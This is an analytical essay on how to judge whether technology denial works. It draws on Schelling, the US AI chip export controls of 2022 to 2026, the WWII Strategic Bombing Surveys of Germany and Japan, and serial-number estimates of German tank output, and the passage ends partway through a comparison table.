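# Measuring whether technology denial works: bombing surveys, sanctions research, the Cold War embargo and AI chip controls

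## What it means for technology denial to work

Technology denial is the attempt to keep a rival from having or making a technology. A government can do it by force, by embargo, or by export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping listed goods abroad. In the Second World War, Allied air forces bombed German industry. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In each case, officials had to judge the results while the rival hid its true condition.

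They also had to decide what would count as a result. The economic historian Harrison (2023) argues in *Economic Warfare* that the only test of economic warfare is how far the adversary's fighting power falls, and that any market the adversary loses along the way is incidental. That criterion is clear, but it suits wartime. In peacetime, a government usually wants several things from the same policy and can get one without the others.

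### Denial, coercion and the other aims

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength, from coercion, which uses the threat of pain to change what the opponent decides. Denial belongs with brute force, since it limits what a rival can do and doesn't need the rival's cooperation. Schelling's example of jail shows why the difference matters for measurement, because the same prison has opposite measures of success depending on its purpose. If jail is meant to keep criminals out of mischief, success is the number of people behind bars, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, success is how few the state has to lock up.

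Export controls can also serve as both denial and coercion. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. In July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An interruption of a few weeks cannot have denied Chinese chip designers much. It looks like a success as coercion, but the order of events does not show how much the software control influenced China's decision compared with everything else under discussion in the tariff talks.

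Schelling adds that the same act can coerce at one level and merely obstruct at another. The German bombs of 1940 might frighten Londoners into staying away from work, but for Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, not a reason to change policy. Similarly, a chip control may push a Chinese company to redesign its products without changing the Chinese government's aims.

Delay is a weaker form of denial, in which the rival gets the technology, but later. Its value depends on what the other side does with the time. Export controls, like sanctions, can also serve as signals meant to influence an adversary's behaviour, an idea that the diplomat Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces to a 1979 article by Representative Jonathan Bingham. A signal can succeed even if every restricted item still gets through, provided the intended audience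 understands it.

Last, a government may simply want to make its rival spend more. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Schelling (1967) imagines an attacker who buys a five-cent bullet and an opponent who buys a hundred-dollar nylon vest to stop it. The attacker's investment is an excellent one even though the bullet never wounds anyone. But a loss to the enemy does not always weaken its forces. In Schelling's example of a fuel shortage, the forces lose nothing if the enemy passes the shortage on to civilians, who then have less heat in their houses. Similarly, a rival's extra spending on substitutes for chips weakens it in the contest only if the money would otherwise have gone into the contest.

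Suppose a country under embargo makes its own version of a denied chip, two years late and at three times the price. The embargo has failed at denial in the strict sense, but it has succeeded in delaying the country and perhaps in raising its costs. It has failed as coercion if the country's aims are unchanged, and it may have backfired if it persuaded the country's leaders never to depend on foreign suppliers again. An analyst who reports only that the policy "worked" or "did not work" has judged it by one of these measures without saying which.

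### The cost to the side that imposes it

Schelling's definition is stricter than any of these. In a 1958 passage that Merton quotes, Schelling counted export controls among the weapons of economic warfare. In his account, their purpose is to weaken another country's military "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them, including a loss of its own military strength. By this definition, a control could do real damage to the target and still fail because it harmed the imposing country too much.

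Merton's example is the American satellite industry. A 1999 law tightened controls on satellite technology to keep it from China, and European competitors gained. The US share of the world market in commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. But the 1995 figure is from four years before the law, and European makers might have won part of that market anyway.

Comparing the two sides' losses requires what Schelling (in the 1967 paper) calls an exchange rate, a judgement of how much a loss to the rival is worth in terms of one's own losses. Neither dollar amounts nor percentages of national income can supply it, because a loss of the same size may matter a great deal to one side's forces and hardly at all to the other's. There is no agreed exchange rate for chips. A study that finds a large effect on China therefore addresses only half of Schelling's question,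 and most of the evidence on chip controls concerns that half.

### The outcome without the policy

The satellite figures compare outcomes before and after the policy, but a test needs the policy's effect, which is the outcome with the policy minus the outcome there would have been without it. Nobody can observe the outcome without the policy, which is called the counterfactual.

The effect of export controls is the difference between what a rival has under them and what it would have had without them. Suppose a rival starts with 100 units of compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, and has 300 after four years under controls. If it would have reached 500 without them, the effect is 300 − 500 = −200, so the controls removed 200/500, or 40 percent, of the compute it would have had. Someone comparing only the rival's compute before and after would conclude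 that the controls failed, because it tripled.

The estimated effect depends on the counterfactual of 500. If the counterfactual is 350 instead, the controls removed only 14 percent of the rival's compute. If it is 250, because the rival would have neglected its chip industry without the controls, then the controls raised its compute by 20 percent. All three counterfactuals are equally consistent with the observed 300, so counting the rival's chips more precisely would not help to choose between them.

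Estimating a delay from the same numbers requires a further assumption about how the rival would have grown without the controls. If it would have gone from 100 to 500 in equal yearly steps, it would have reached 300 after two years, so the controls delayed it by two years. If it would have grown by a constant percentage, about 50 percent a year, it would have reached 300 after roughly 2.7 years, so the delay was about 1.3 years.

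A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the policy's effect. If the country that imposes the controls grows from 200 units to 2,000 over the same four years, its lead over the rival widens from 2 to 1 to almost 7 to 1. Without the controls, the lead would still reach 4 to 1, because the country is building so fast itself. The real situation is similar. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes the chip controls as one half of a strategy whose other half is industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad that add to American compute. A widening gap therefore reflects both the controls and the added American compute.

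### From a chip to a strategic advantage

Three technical terms recur below. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the accelerator to supply data fast enough to keep it running. Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Older deep ultraviolet machines can print finer patterns than they were built for by splitting one pattern into several exposures. According to CSIS, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to reach a 7-nanometre process in 2022.

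No government restricts these things for their own sake. The policy depends on a chain of effects:

1. The controls keep chips, memory and chipmaking tools from the rival.
2. The rival therefore has less compute.
3. With less compute, its developers train weaker models, or train them later.
4. Its armed forces and companies get less use out of AI.
5. The country that imposed the controls gains a strategic advantage.

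Success at one step does not prove success at the next, because the rival can make up losses along the way. Between the first step and the second, it can draw on stockpiles, buy chips that fall just under the legal limit, make its own, or rent computing power in another country over a network. Between compute and models, better algorithms can get more from the same hardware. A model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for most military and commercial purposes, and a country with excellent models may use them poorly. A loss at the start of the chain can therefore have no effect at the end. But if a small lead in models turns out to have large effects, a modest loss of chips matters more than its size suggests.

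CSIS proposes compute as the main unit for measuring the effect of AI chip controls but warns against using national totals. China could be far behind in total compute and still gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. On that view, the right measure is the most compute a Chinese developer can assemble in one place. CSIS expects concentrating chips this way to serve China for some years and then to fail, as training a single frontier model comes to need millions of chips. The forecast assumes that compute requirements keep growing as they have. If the forecast is right, the controls would fail an early test and pass a later one without any change in the policy.

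### Why the rival hides its strength as well as its weakness

A country under embargo has reason to hide its weaknesses, because outsiders who knew which machine or material its factories most lacked would know what to restrict next. CSIS expects China to keep its manufacturing capacity and its yields (the share of usable chips in each batch) opaque for this reason. The country also has reason to hide its strengths, since a visible breakthrough invites tighter controls before it has finished building what it needs. CSIS suggests that China might place large computing clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where their demand for power would not stand out, and that the United States might learn of a major advance only one or two years later. Public targets may also mislead if officials set them high enough to show ambition but low enough to avoid causing alarm.

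Much of this is conjecture about how a planner in Beijing would reason, but some of the obstruction is on record. When BIS announced its October 2022 rules, it also set a timetable for penalising companies whose governments block American inspectors from checking where licensed goods have gone. A company would face a first listing after 60 days of inaction and a harsher one after a further 60. The secrecy makes the controls hard to test, because China might stay silent or boast whether the policy is working or has failed.

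### The American controls and their stated aims

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes him as saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

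The rules followed on 7 October. They required licences for advanced computing chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment to make advanced chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave a narrower purpose than Sullivan's. It said China was using such chips for weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, for faster military decisions, and for human rights abuses. Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of keeping "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. But at a public briefing on 13 October, BIS officials tied the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the lead, as Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records. The agency had given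 two aims within a week, and a control could achieve the first without achieving the second.

Nvidia responded to the rules with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips with slower connections between chips. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to cover them. It again named Chinese military modernisation in the heading of its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the goal more broadly in remarks quoted in Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023), saying it had always been to limit Chinese access to "advanced semiconductors that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence." According to Export Compliance Daily, she also told reporters on a call that control over computing power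 would "significantly slow" China's next generation of frontier AI. This aim of delay is the most testable thing any of these officials said, though she gave no number of months or years. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

The Congressional Research Service lists a further purpose, to slow China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. This is hard to reconcile with the other purposes, because a control that cuts Chinese laboratories off from foreign accelerators also gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. The measure of one aim may therefore improve as the measure of the other gets worse.

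Under President Trump the policy tightened, then loosened. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. (The Congressional Research Service's chronology puts this in May, but the Nvidia filing it cites dates from 9 April.) According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume sales. By August BIS had approved them, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. By 2026 the administration had also licensed exports of the more powerful H200. The case for such sales rests on an aim that was not in the 2022 announcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other opponents of tighter controls argue that China should stay dependent on American compute. By that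 standard, large chip sales to China are a success.

Remote access stayed open throughout. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in, say, Malaysia that it could not have bought for a data centre at home. BIS announced a rule narrowing this gap on 15 November 2026, filed the text for public inspection on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on the 19th, when it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier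 knows will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Its stated aim, in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November. By the end of the month, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was reporting that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the new rule's effect on China's rented compute may not appear in any data until well into 2027.

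## Bombing surveys: inspecting the enemy after victory

After its defeat in 1945, Germany could no longer hide the condition of its industry. American investigators walked through the factories that Allied aircraft had bombed, read the firms' production records and questioned the minister who had run the war economy. Analysts of embargoes and export controls rarely get evidence this good. The bombing surveys show how much investigators can learn about technology denial when they have nearly full access, and what remains uncertain even then.

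### How the American survey worked

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to find out what strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's industry and cities rather than its troops in the field) had done to Germany. President Truman later extended the survey to Japan. The chairman, Franklin D'Olier, ran an insurance company, and the directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the financier Paul Nitze and the lawyer George Ball. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), which reprints the summary reports on both countries, gives the planned staff as 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men.

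Survey teams followed close behind the front to reach documents before they disappeared, and four staff members died. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the teams inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas and questioned thousands of Germans, including almost every surviving political and military leader. They found war records in bank vaults, barns, caves, a hen house and coffins. They could not enter Soviet-held territory, which probably biased the sample slightly because the Germans had moved some aircraft production east to escape the bombing.

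The analysts also needed to estimate what Germany would have produced without bombing. The historian and army officer Gentile (2001) describes in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* how they based this estimate on German production plans. In January 1945 the chairman's office told the field teams that these plans were "the most practical starting point". It warned that subtracting actual from planned output would not give the loss due to bombing. A factory might also miss its target because coal was short or because the target was unrealistic.

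For raids on whole cities, the analysts had a better method. They compared the shortfall from planned output at plants in bombed areas with the shortfall at undamaged plants elsewhere. If the first group fell 30 percent short and the second 10 percent, the analysts would attribute the 20-point difference to bombing. This works only if the raids did not affect the second group. If an undamaged factory missed its plan because it was waiting for parts from a bombed one, the method would understate the damage.

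A detailed study of ten cities found that production dropped moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most industrial plants stood on the edges of the cities, away from the worst destruction. The Survey concluded that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected German war production. It did not base this conclusion on the continued rise in total production, which it called inconclusive.

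Another division studied morale by interviewing a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and reading captured letters, 14 percent of which directly expressed lowered morale. According to Gentile, the staff sedated some of the people they interviewed and asked a doctor in the United States for a fast-acting drug that would dissolve in cocktails. The Survey concluded that the bombing had badly depressed Germans, who would have voted to leave the war if they could. But they lived in a police state and most of them kept working, so the bombing did not coerce the government into changing its decisions.

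Captured papers sometimes settled questions that no outsider could have answered. German steel firms had to record each loss of production and its cause, and their records showed that air-raid alerts reduced output more than bomb damage did in 1943. During that year's attack on the Ruhr, the main steel region, production there fell by about 10 percent, although the *New York Times* had reported a fall of 50 percent. Secret minutes show that Hitler ordered officials not to contradict the newspaper because he wanted to create that impression.

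### Ball bearings

Bearings looked like an ideal target because war production could not do without them and about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked it, and production there fell to 35 percent of its pre-raid level in September. On 14 October another 228 bombers flew to Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their fighter escort. The Americans lost 62 of them, with 138 more damaged, and did not attack the town again for four months.

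The Germans used the time to put one official in charge, with unlimited priority for labour and materials, and to begin dispersing the industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and factories drew on substantial stocks. The bombs had also damaged buildings far more than the machine tools inside them, so much of the capacity survived. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level, and the Survey, in the text Air University Press reprints, found no evidence that the raids had had "any measurable effect on essential war production". The attack had succeeded at the first step in the chain of effects, but stocks and substitution kept the loss from reaching the next.

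This verdict applies to the raids the Americans flew, with a long gap between them, and does not show that bearings were a bad target. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later said that a harder attack on bearings would have had a major effect on the economy, according to *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011), by the historian and retired air force pilot Phillip Meilinger. Speer knew the industry, but he was judging an attack that never took place.

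### Aircraft

In the second half of 1943 the Allies dropped 5,092 tons of bombs on 14 aircraft plants. The number of Me 109s, Germany's standard fighter, that the German air force accepted each month after test flights fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. This was partly because the Germans split large plants into small ones, and partly because bad weather delayed test flights and pushed some acceptances into later months. In the last week of February 1944 the Americans dropped another 3,636 tons, and within weeks they had hit every known aircraft plant in Germany.

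The German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It reported accepting 39,807 in all of 1944, against 15,596 in 1942, before any plant had been attacked. Airframe factories had had far more capacity than they used. In 1941 the chief of the air staff had objected to building more than 360 fighters a month because he would not know what to do with them. After the February raids, Speer's ministry took over production from the air force, put idle capacity to work, cut the number of models and spread the work among small sites. The higher output may have come with lower quality and fewer spare parts, though witnesses disagreed about this.

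Yet the German air force collapsed in the same months. American long-range fighters had begun escorting bombers deep into Germany, with orders to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. Allied crews claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944, though such claims are a poor measure of losses. Experienced German pilots died with their aircraft. German generals said they had 80 operational planes in France to oppose the Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June (D-Day).

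The bombers helped bring about the collapse of the German fighter force by drawing its planes into battles they could not avoid, not by cutting aircraft production. Germany ran short of trained pilots, and then of fuel, while the supply of airframes kept growing. An analyst could therefore have judged the campaign a failure from aircraft output alone, or a triumph from the scarcity of German fighters over Normandy.

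### Oil

Fuel was different because it had been scarce throughout the war. Thirteen synthetic oil plants produced most of Germany's supply and nearly all of its aviation petrol. When the Allies began attacking them in May 1944, these plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons a month. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

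The Germans again appointed an official with overriding powers, Edmund Geilenberg, who put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction. The repairs went fast, but this time the bombers came back. At Leuna, the largest plant, a raid on 12 May stopped production, and several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days. After another raid on 28 May, output climbed to 75 percent of capacity by early July. After further attacks it reached 53 percent on 19 July and 35 percent on 27 July, before more raids kept the plant closed until the middle of October. Output got back to 28 percent in November and 15 percent in January, and it averaged 9 percent over the whole period.

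The Allies used 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs to keep this one plant's output down. That was one and a half times the tonnage they had dropped on the bearing industry. The Germans could not divide a synthetic oil plant among small workshops, as they had done with aircraft production, and Geilenberg's underground works were still unfinished when the war ended.

Fuel stocks delayed the effect on the armed forces but did not prevent it. Consumption exceeded production from May onwards, and within six months the reserves were nearly gone. In August the air force cut the final running-in of new engines from two hours to half an hour, and it shortened pilot training, which was already short. In December the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, hoping to capture Allied supplies. In February and March 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the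 Soviet advance, but the tanks had no petrol, so the Soviets overran them. In this case the Survey could trace the loss of fuel from the bombed plants to the battlefield. The Soviet army's occupation of Romania in August 1944 also contributed to the shortage by taking away another large source of oil.

The plants also made synthetic nitrogen and rubber, and losing them affected the military to different degrees. Monthly production of nitrogen, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives, fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000. The government protected ammunition by taking nitrogen from farmers, whose share of the supply was to fall from 54 percent to 25 and then to zero. By the end of 1944 there was almost none left to take from them, and munitions makers were padding shells with rock salt. Synthetic rubber production fell to about a sixth of its peak, but the Survey found no sign that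 a lack of rubber had limited the German army before the war ended.

The Survey concluded from these cases that no single attack puts an indispensable industry permanently out of action. It also noted that German officials worried far more about industries that supplied all the others, such as oil, power, steel and transport, than about factories making finished weapons.

### What the records could not settle

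Acceptances of German fighters peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, yet only a minority of these aircraft ever appeared in combat. The Survey could not determine what happened to the rest. They may have been lost on the way to their bases, destroyed on the ground, or left idle for lack of fuel and pilots. Officials may also have inflated the figures by reporting aircraft that did not exist. If they did, the rise in aircraft output, which is the Survey's best-known evidence of German resilience, was smaller than recorded.

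Witnesses were of limited help. German air generals disagreed with one another about the missing aircraft, and Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, told his interrogators, "The more I have been asked about these things, the clearer they become."

The other large gap concerns the last months of the war. From the autumn of 1944 the Allies dropped far heavier loads on German cities while also attacking railways, canals and oil plants, and their armies were advancing on both sides. Monthly steel production in Germany and the occupied countries fell from 2,570,000 tons in July to 1,000,000 in December. The Survey attributed about 490,000 tons of that fall to lost territory. The remaining million or so came from city raids, damaged gas and electricity supplies, and failing transport, all at once. Weekly railway wagon loadings fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 in early March.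 The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the economy. It was sure that the late city raids had mattered too, but said it could not assess their effect separately. More documents would not have helped much, because no part of Germany had suffered one of these kinds of damage without the others.

### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

The Survey was much less cautious about Japan. Its summary of July 1946 says that Japan would have surrendered "certainly prior to 31 December 1945", and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration of war or any plan for an invasion.

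There was a case for this. Blockade and bombing had left Japan almost defenceless. In June 1945 the Emperor had told the six members of the Supreme War Direction Council, the inner cabinet, that they needed a plan to end the war at once. All six agreed that the war should end, but only three would accept unconditional surrender, while the others insisted on conditions. The Survey thought continued command of the air over Japan would have been enough to overcome the remaining resistance.

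The summary's own narrative raises a problem for this estimate. After the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, the council was still split exactly as before. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the Emperor, who decided to surrender. If that fear helped break the deadlock, then without it something else would have had to do so by November or December, and months of conventional bombing had not done so by August. The summary also says there is little point in trying to attribute the surrender precisely to any one cause, yet it gives a date by which Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or the threat of invasion.

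Gentile went back to the interrogations. The Survey had relied on them heavily because the Japanese had kept few industrial records and destroyed many of those. Nitze asked Prince Konoye, a former prime minister, how long the war would have lasted without the atomic bomb. Konoye replied that it would probably have lasted all year, and probably beyond 1 November. D'Olier then asked whether Japan would have surrendered without either the bomb or the Soviet attack. Konoye said the army had dug itself into mountain caves to fight on, though he thought the Emperor would have done something to stop it. This mixed evidence does not support the word "certainly". Gentile says the published reports left out testimony of this kind. Nitze, who wrote the summary, recalled in his memoirs that he had already believed in July 1945 that Japan would surrender without the bomb.

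Historians still disagree on the question. Barton Bernstein of Stanford University argued that no single alternative to the bomb would have ended the war as fast, according to a summary by Walker that the History News Network quotes. Bernstein thought it "very likely, though certainly not definite" that a combination of alternatives would have ended it before 1 November. That combination included Soviet entry into the war, which the Survey had left out of its scenario. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* goes further, arguing that the Soviet attack influenced Japan's decision to surrender more than Hiroshima did. The historians Asada and Frank hold the opposite view. If the Soviet attack did matter more, the weakest part of the Survey's claim is that Japan would have surrendered without it.

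The exact date of surrender matters. Bernstein cites estimates of about a hundred thousand deaths for each week the war continued. A surrender on 31 October would have proved the Survey right, but at that rate over a million more people would have died than with the August surrender.

### Who chose the questions

Gentile's larger charge is that air force officers had shaped the findings before the civilians arrived. The Army Air Forces were still part of the army in 1944 and wanted to become a separate service after the war. Between March and November their officers drew up the Survey's questions and designed its divisions. One group they consulted, the Economic Objectives Unit, raised the "wider question" of whether the United States had been right to put so many resources into air power. The Unit thought this question should come second to measuring the damage, and the officers left it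 out altogether. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Survey's military division, advised his colleagues in 1945 to "know what you are looking for, then seek to confirm it".

Around the start of 1944, a committee of historians told General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, that bombing would not defeat Germany without an invasion. One of his generals wanted the report filed where President Roosevelt would not see it. Arnold sent it to Roosevelt, but with a covering note that changed its conclusion. According to Gentile, the only historian anyone then considered for the Survey's staff was the man who wrote its chronicle.

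Meilinger (2001) replied the same year in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, a review of the book. He points out that Gentile does not dispute the Survey's findings, which rest on more data than any critic has had time to go through. He finds it hard to imagine anyone pressing men like Galbraith, Nitze and Ball into distorting their results. Arnold had asked for impartiality, and D'Olier said nobody had shown the slightest inclination to interfere.

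Meilinger has the stronger argument about the results in Europe. An air force that controlled the conclusions is unlikely to have published the ones about ball bearings and aircraft. By Gentile's own account, Galbraith and Ball objected that a draft of the final report praised the air force too much, and had a heated argument over rewriting it. A former member of the Survey recalls in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that the air force thought the findings deeply damaging to its mission. General Spaatz, who had commanded the American bombers in Europe, supposedly refused to read the report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008).

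The Pacific report is harder to defend. Gentile compared its drafts and found that the published version dropped a criticism of high-level bombing against ships and recommended a third armed service alongside the army and navy. Meilinger also does not really answer the objection about the Survey's questions, because honest economists can give accurate answers to a question that somebody else has narrowed. The Survey asked how much the bombing damaged Germany's capacity to make war, not whether the same effort would have done more in some other form, which is the comparison that Schelling's test of economic warfare requires.

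### Output that was never produced

Britain made a much smaller survey. Churchill forbade anything more than a modest study, according to Ehlers's *Bombers, 'Butchers,' and Britain's Bête Noire*, a defence of the British bomber force. The survey was mostly statistical and stayed unpublished until the 1990s. It concluded, much as the American survey did, that city raids had little effect on industrial production.

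Later historians have challenged this by disputing how much slack the German economy had. The Survey thought it was under-mobilised for most of the war. Many factories worked a single shift, few women had joined the workforce, and Speer could triple arms production after 1942 largely by removing inefficiencies. Galbraith's division even suggested that the early raids had helped Speer, because the emergency let him break bureaucratic resistance. According to the recollection in American Heritage, workers from banks, shops and restaurants became available to the shipyards after the great raids on Hamburg.

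Ehlers draws on Richard Overy and Adam Tooze, who worked in the German archives and found that the economy was already near capacity by 1943. If they are right, Germany had little idle capacity to absorb the effects of bombing. Germany lost about 400,000 tons of steel to the British attack on the Ruhr that spring and summer, and factories far away ran short of parts. In Tooze's words, the attack "stopped Speer's armaments miracle in its tracks", and production did not start to grow again until early 1944. Overy stresses that raids disrupted supply networks in ways that no manager could predict. The Survey's comparison of cities was likely to miss this disruption, because it would have lowered output in undamaged plants as well.

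By this account, the main effect of bombing was to prevent production, which inspectors cannot observe in a ruined factory. Ehlers, citing Overy, gives the loss as 35 percent of the tanks, 31 percent of the aircraft and 42 percent of the lorries that Germany would otherwise have built. He adds that Germany could have built 55,000 more aircraft, but that is inconsistent with a 31 percent loss. If the 39,807 aircraft built in 1944 were 31 percent too few, the full number would have been about 57,700 and the loss about 18,000. The figure of 55,000 looks more like total output without bombing than the amount lost. Both estimates depend on what Germany could really have built, and the chairman's office had warned its own staff about relying on plans to judge that.

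Germany also had to keep some of the weapons it did build at home for air defence. Ehlers reports that anti-aircraft guns took 14 percent of war production in early 1940 and 29 percent in early 1943. By then 11,000 of the 15,000 guns were in Germany, along with about a million men. The eastern front had 60 percent of German air strength in the summer of 1942 and 36 percent a year later. Meilinger writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that 2.5 million workers were clearing rubble, rebuilding and moving factories, and that air defence took a third of the war economy by D-Day.

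Not all of this was a loss to the front. Many of the gun crews were too old or too young to fight there, as Ehlers concedes, and extra fighter aircraft would have needed pilots and petrol that Germany did not have. The guns also shot down a great many bombers. Still, heavy anti-aircraft guns were excellent against tanks, and without the bombing the Soviet army would have faced thousands more of them. This part of the effect began once the Germans decided that they had to defend their cities, so it did not depend on any bomb hitting its target.

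### What else the bombers could have done

The bombing campaign also diverted Allied resources. Britain put 40 to 50 percent of its war production into its air forces, and the United States 35 percent. They lost nearly 159,000 airmen in the air war over Europe, in almost equal numbers. Heavy bombers alone cost the United States $9.2 billion, 5 percent of its spending on arms, according to Meilinger's article. He concludes that the campaign was certainly worth it, because it measurably shortened the war and saved tens of thousands of Allied lives. But he does not say by how many months it shortened the war, which makes it hard to weigh the benefit against the airmen lost. He also does not say what tanks, landing craft or escort ships the same money might have bought.

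A narrower question is whether the same bombers would have achieved more against different targets. By Ehlers's count, heavy bombers had dropped 509,206 tons on the enemy up to May 1944, only 1.1 percent of it on oil targets. An oil campaign begun a year sooner might have failed as the Schweinfurt raids did, though the small share seems wasteful in hindsight. The Allies dropped only 150,700 tons on Germany in the whole of 1943, against 481,400 in the second half of 1944, and until December 1943 they had no fighter that could escort bombers far into Germany. When American bombers made a low-level attack on the Romanian refineries at Ploesti in August 1943, they suffered heavy losses, and deliveries of Romanian oil kept rising until the following April. Tooze suggests instead that Air Chief Marshal Harris, the head of the British bomber force, could have kept attacking the Ruhr in 1943 rather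 than turning to Berlin. This is easier to believe because it needed no new aircraft.

The Survey's own candidate was electricity. Allied planners had left power stations alone, partly because they believed that the German grid could make up a loss in one region with power from another. The captured files showed that it could not. Supply had been precarious since the beginning of the war, and officials worried in secret minutes that the Allies would find out. Destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity, and the Survey believed that the damage would have been slow to repair. Planners had once made a similar argument for bombing Schweinfurt, that an indispensable product was concentrated in a few places. German documents supported the argument for power stations, but the Allies had not tested it by bombing them.

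## Intelligence estimates later checked against the facts

Until the Allies got the German files after the war, their analysts had to estimate German production from outside, as analysts of a closed rival normally must. People later used the files to check how accurate those estimates were.

### Serial numbers on German tanks

Early in the war, Allied agencies estimated German output in two main ways. They projected prewar figures forward, using British or American experience, or they counted German units and multiplied by each unit's standard equipment. Spies and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any output figure at any factory. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) write in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* that analysts fell back on whatever seemed reasonable to them.

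In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured equipment instead. German manufacturers numbered their products to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. If the numbers run in sequence, even a few of them help to estimate the total produced.

Suppose a country numbers its tanks consecutively from 1, and its enemy is equally likely to capture any of them. In an example from Wikipedia's *German tank problem* (2024), four captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. There must be at least 60 tanks, and probably more, since capturing the last one would be a coincidence. The unseen numbers below 60 fall into four gaps of 18, 20, 1 and 17, which average 14. A reasonable guess is that another 14 numbers lie above 60, which gives a total of 74 tanks.

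In general, if m is the highest number seen and k is the number of tanks captured, there are m − k unseen numbers in k gaps. The average gap is therefore m/k − 1, and the estimate is

N = m + m/k − 1

With m = 60 and k = 4, this is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74.

An analyst can also work out the margin of error. If there were 126 tanks, the chance that all four captured tanks would have numbers of 60 or lower is just under 5 percent, so the total probably lies between 60 and about 125. With 20 captured tanks and the same highest number, the upper limit drops to about 68.

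Each type of tank had its own series of chassis numbers, and each manufacturer received bands of numbers within that series. A new model always started in a fresh block of 100, so the last numbers in the previous block often went unused. The analysts detected this in their sample of about 1,200 chassis numbers. Among Mark II tanks, 42 percent of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the last. The analysts corrected their totals for the unused numbers and checked the results against engine serial numbers.

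Ruggles and Brodie later compared the estimates of monthly tank production with the records of Speer's ministry. The conventional estimates were the combined view of American and British agencies in August 1942.

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
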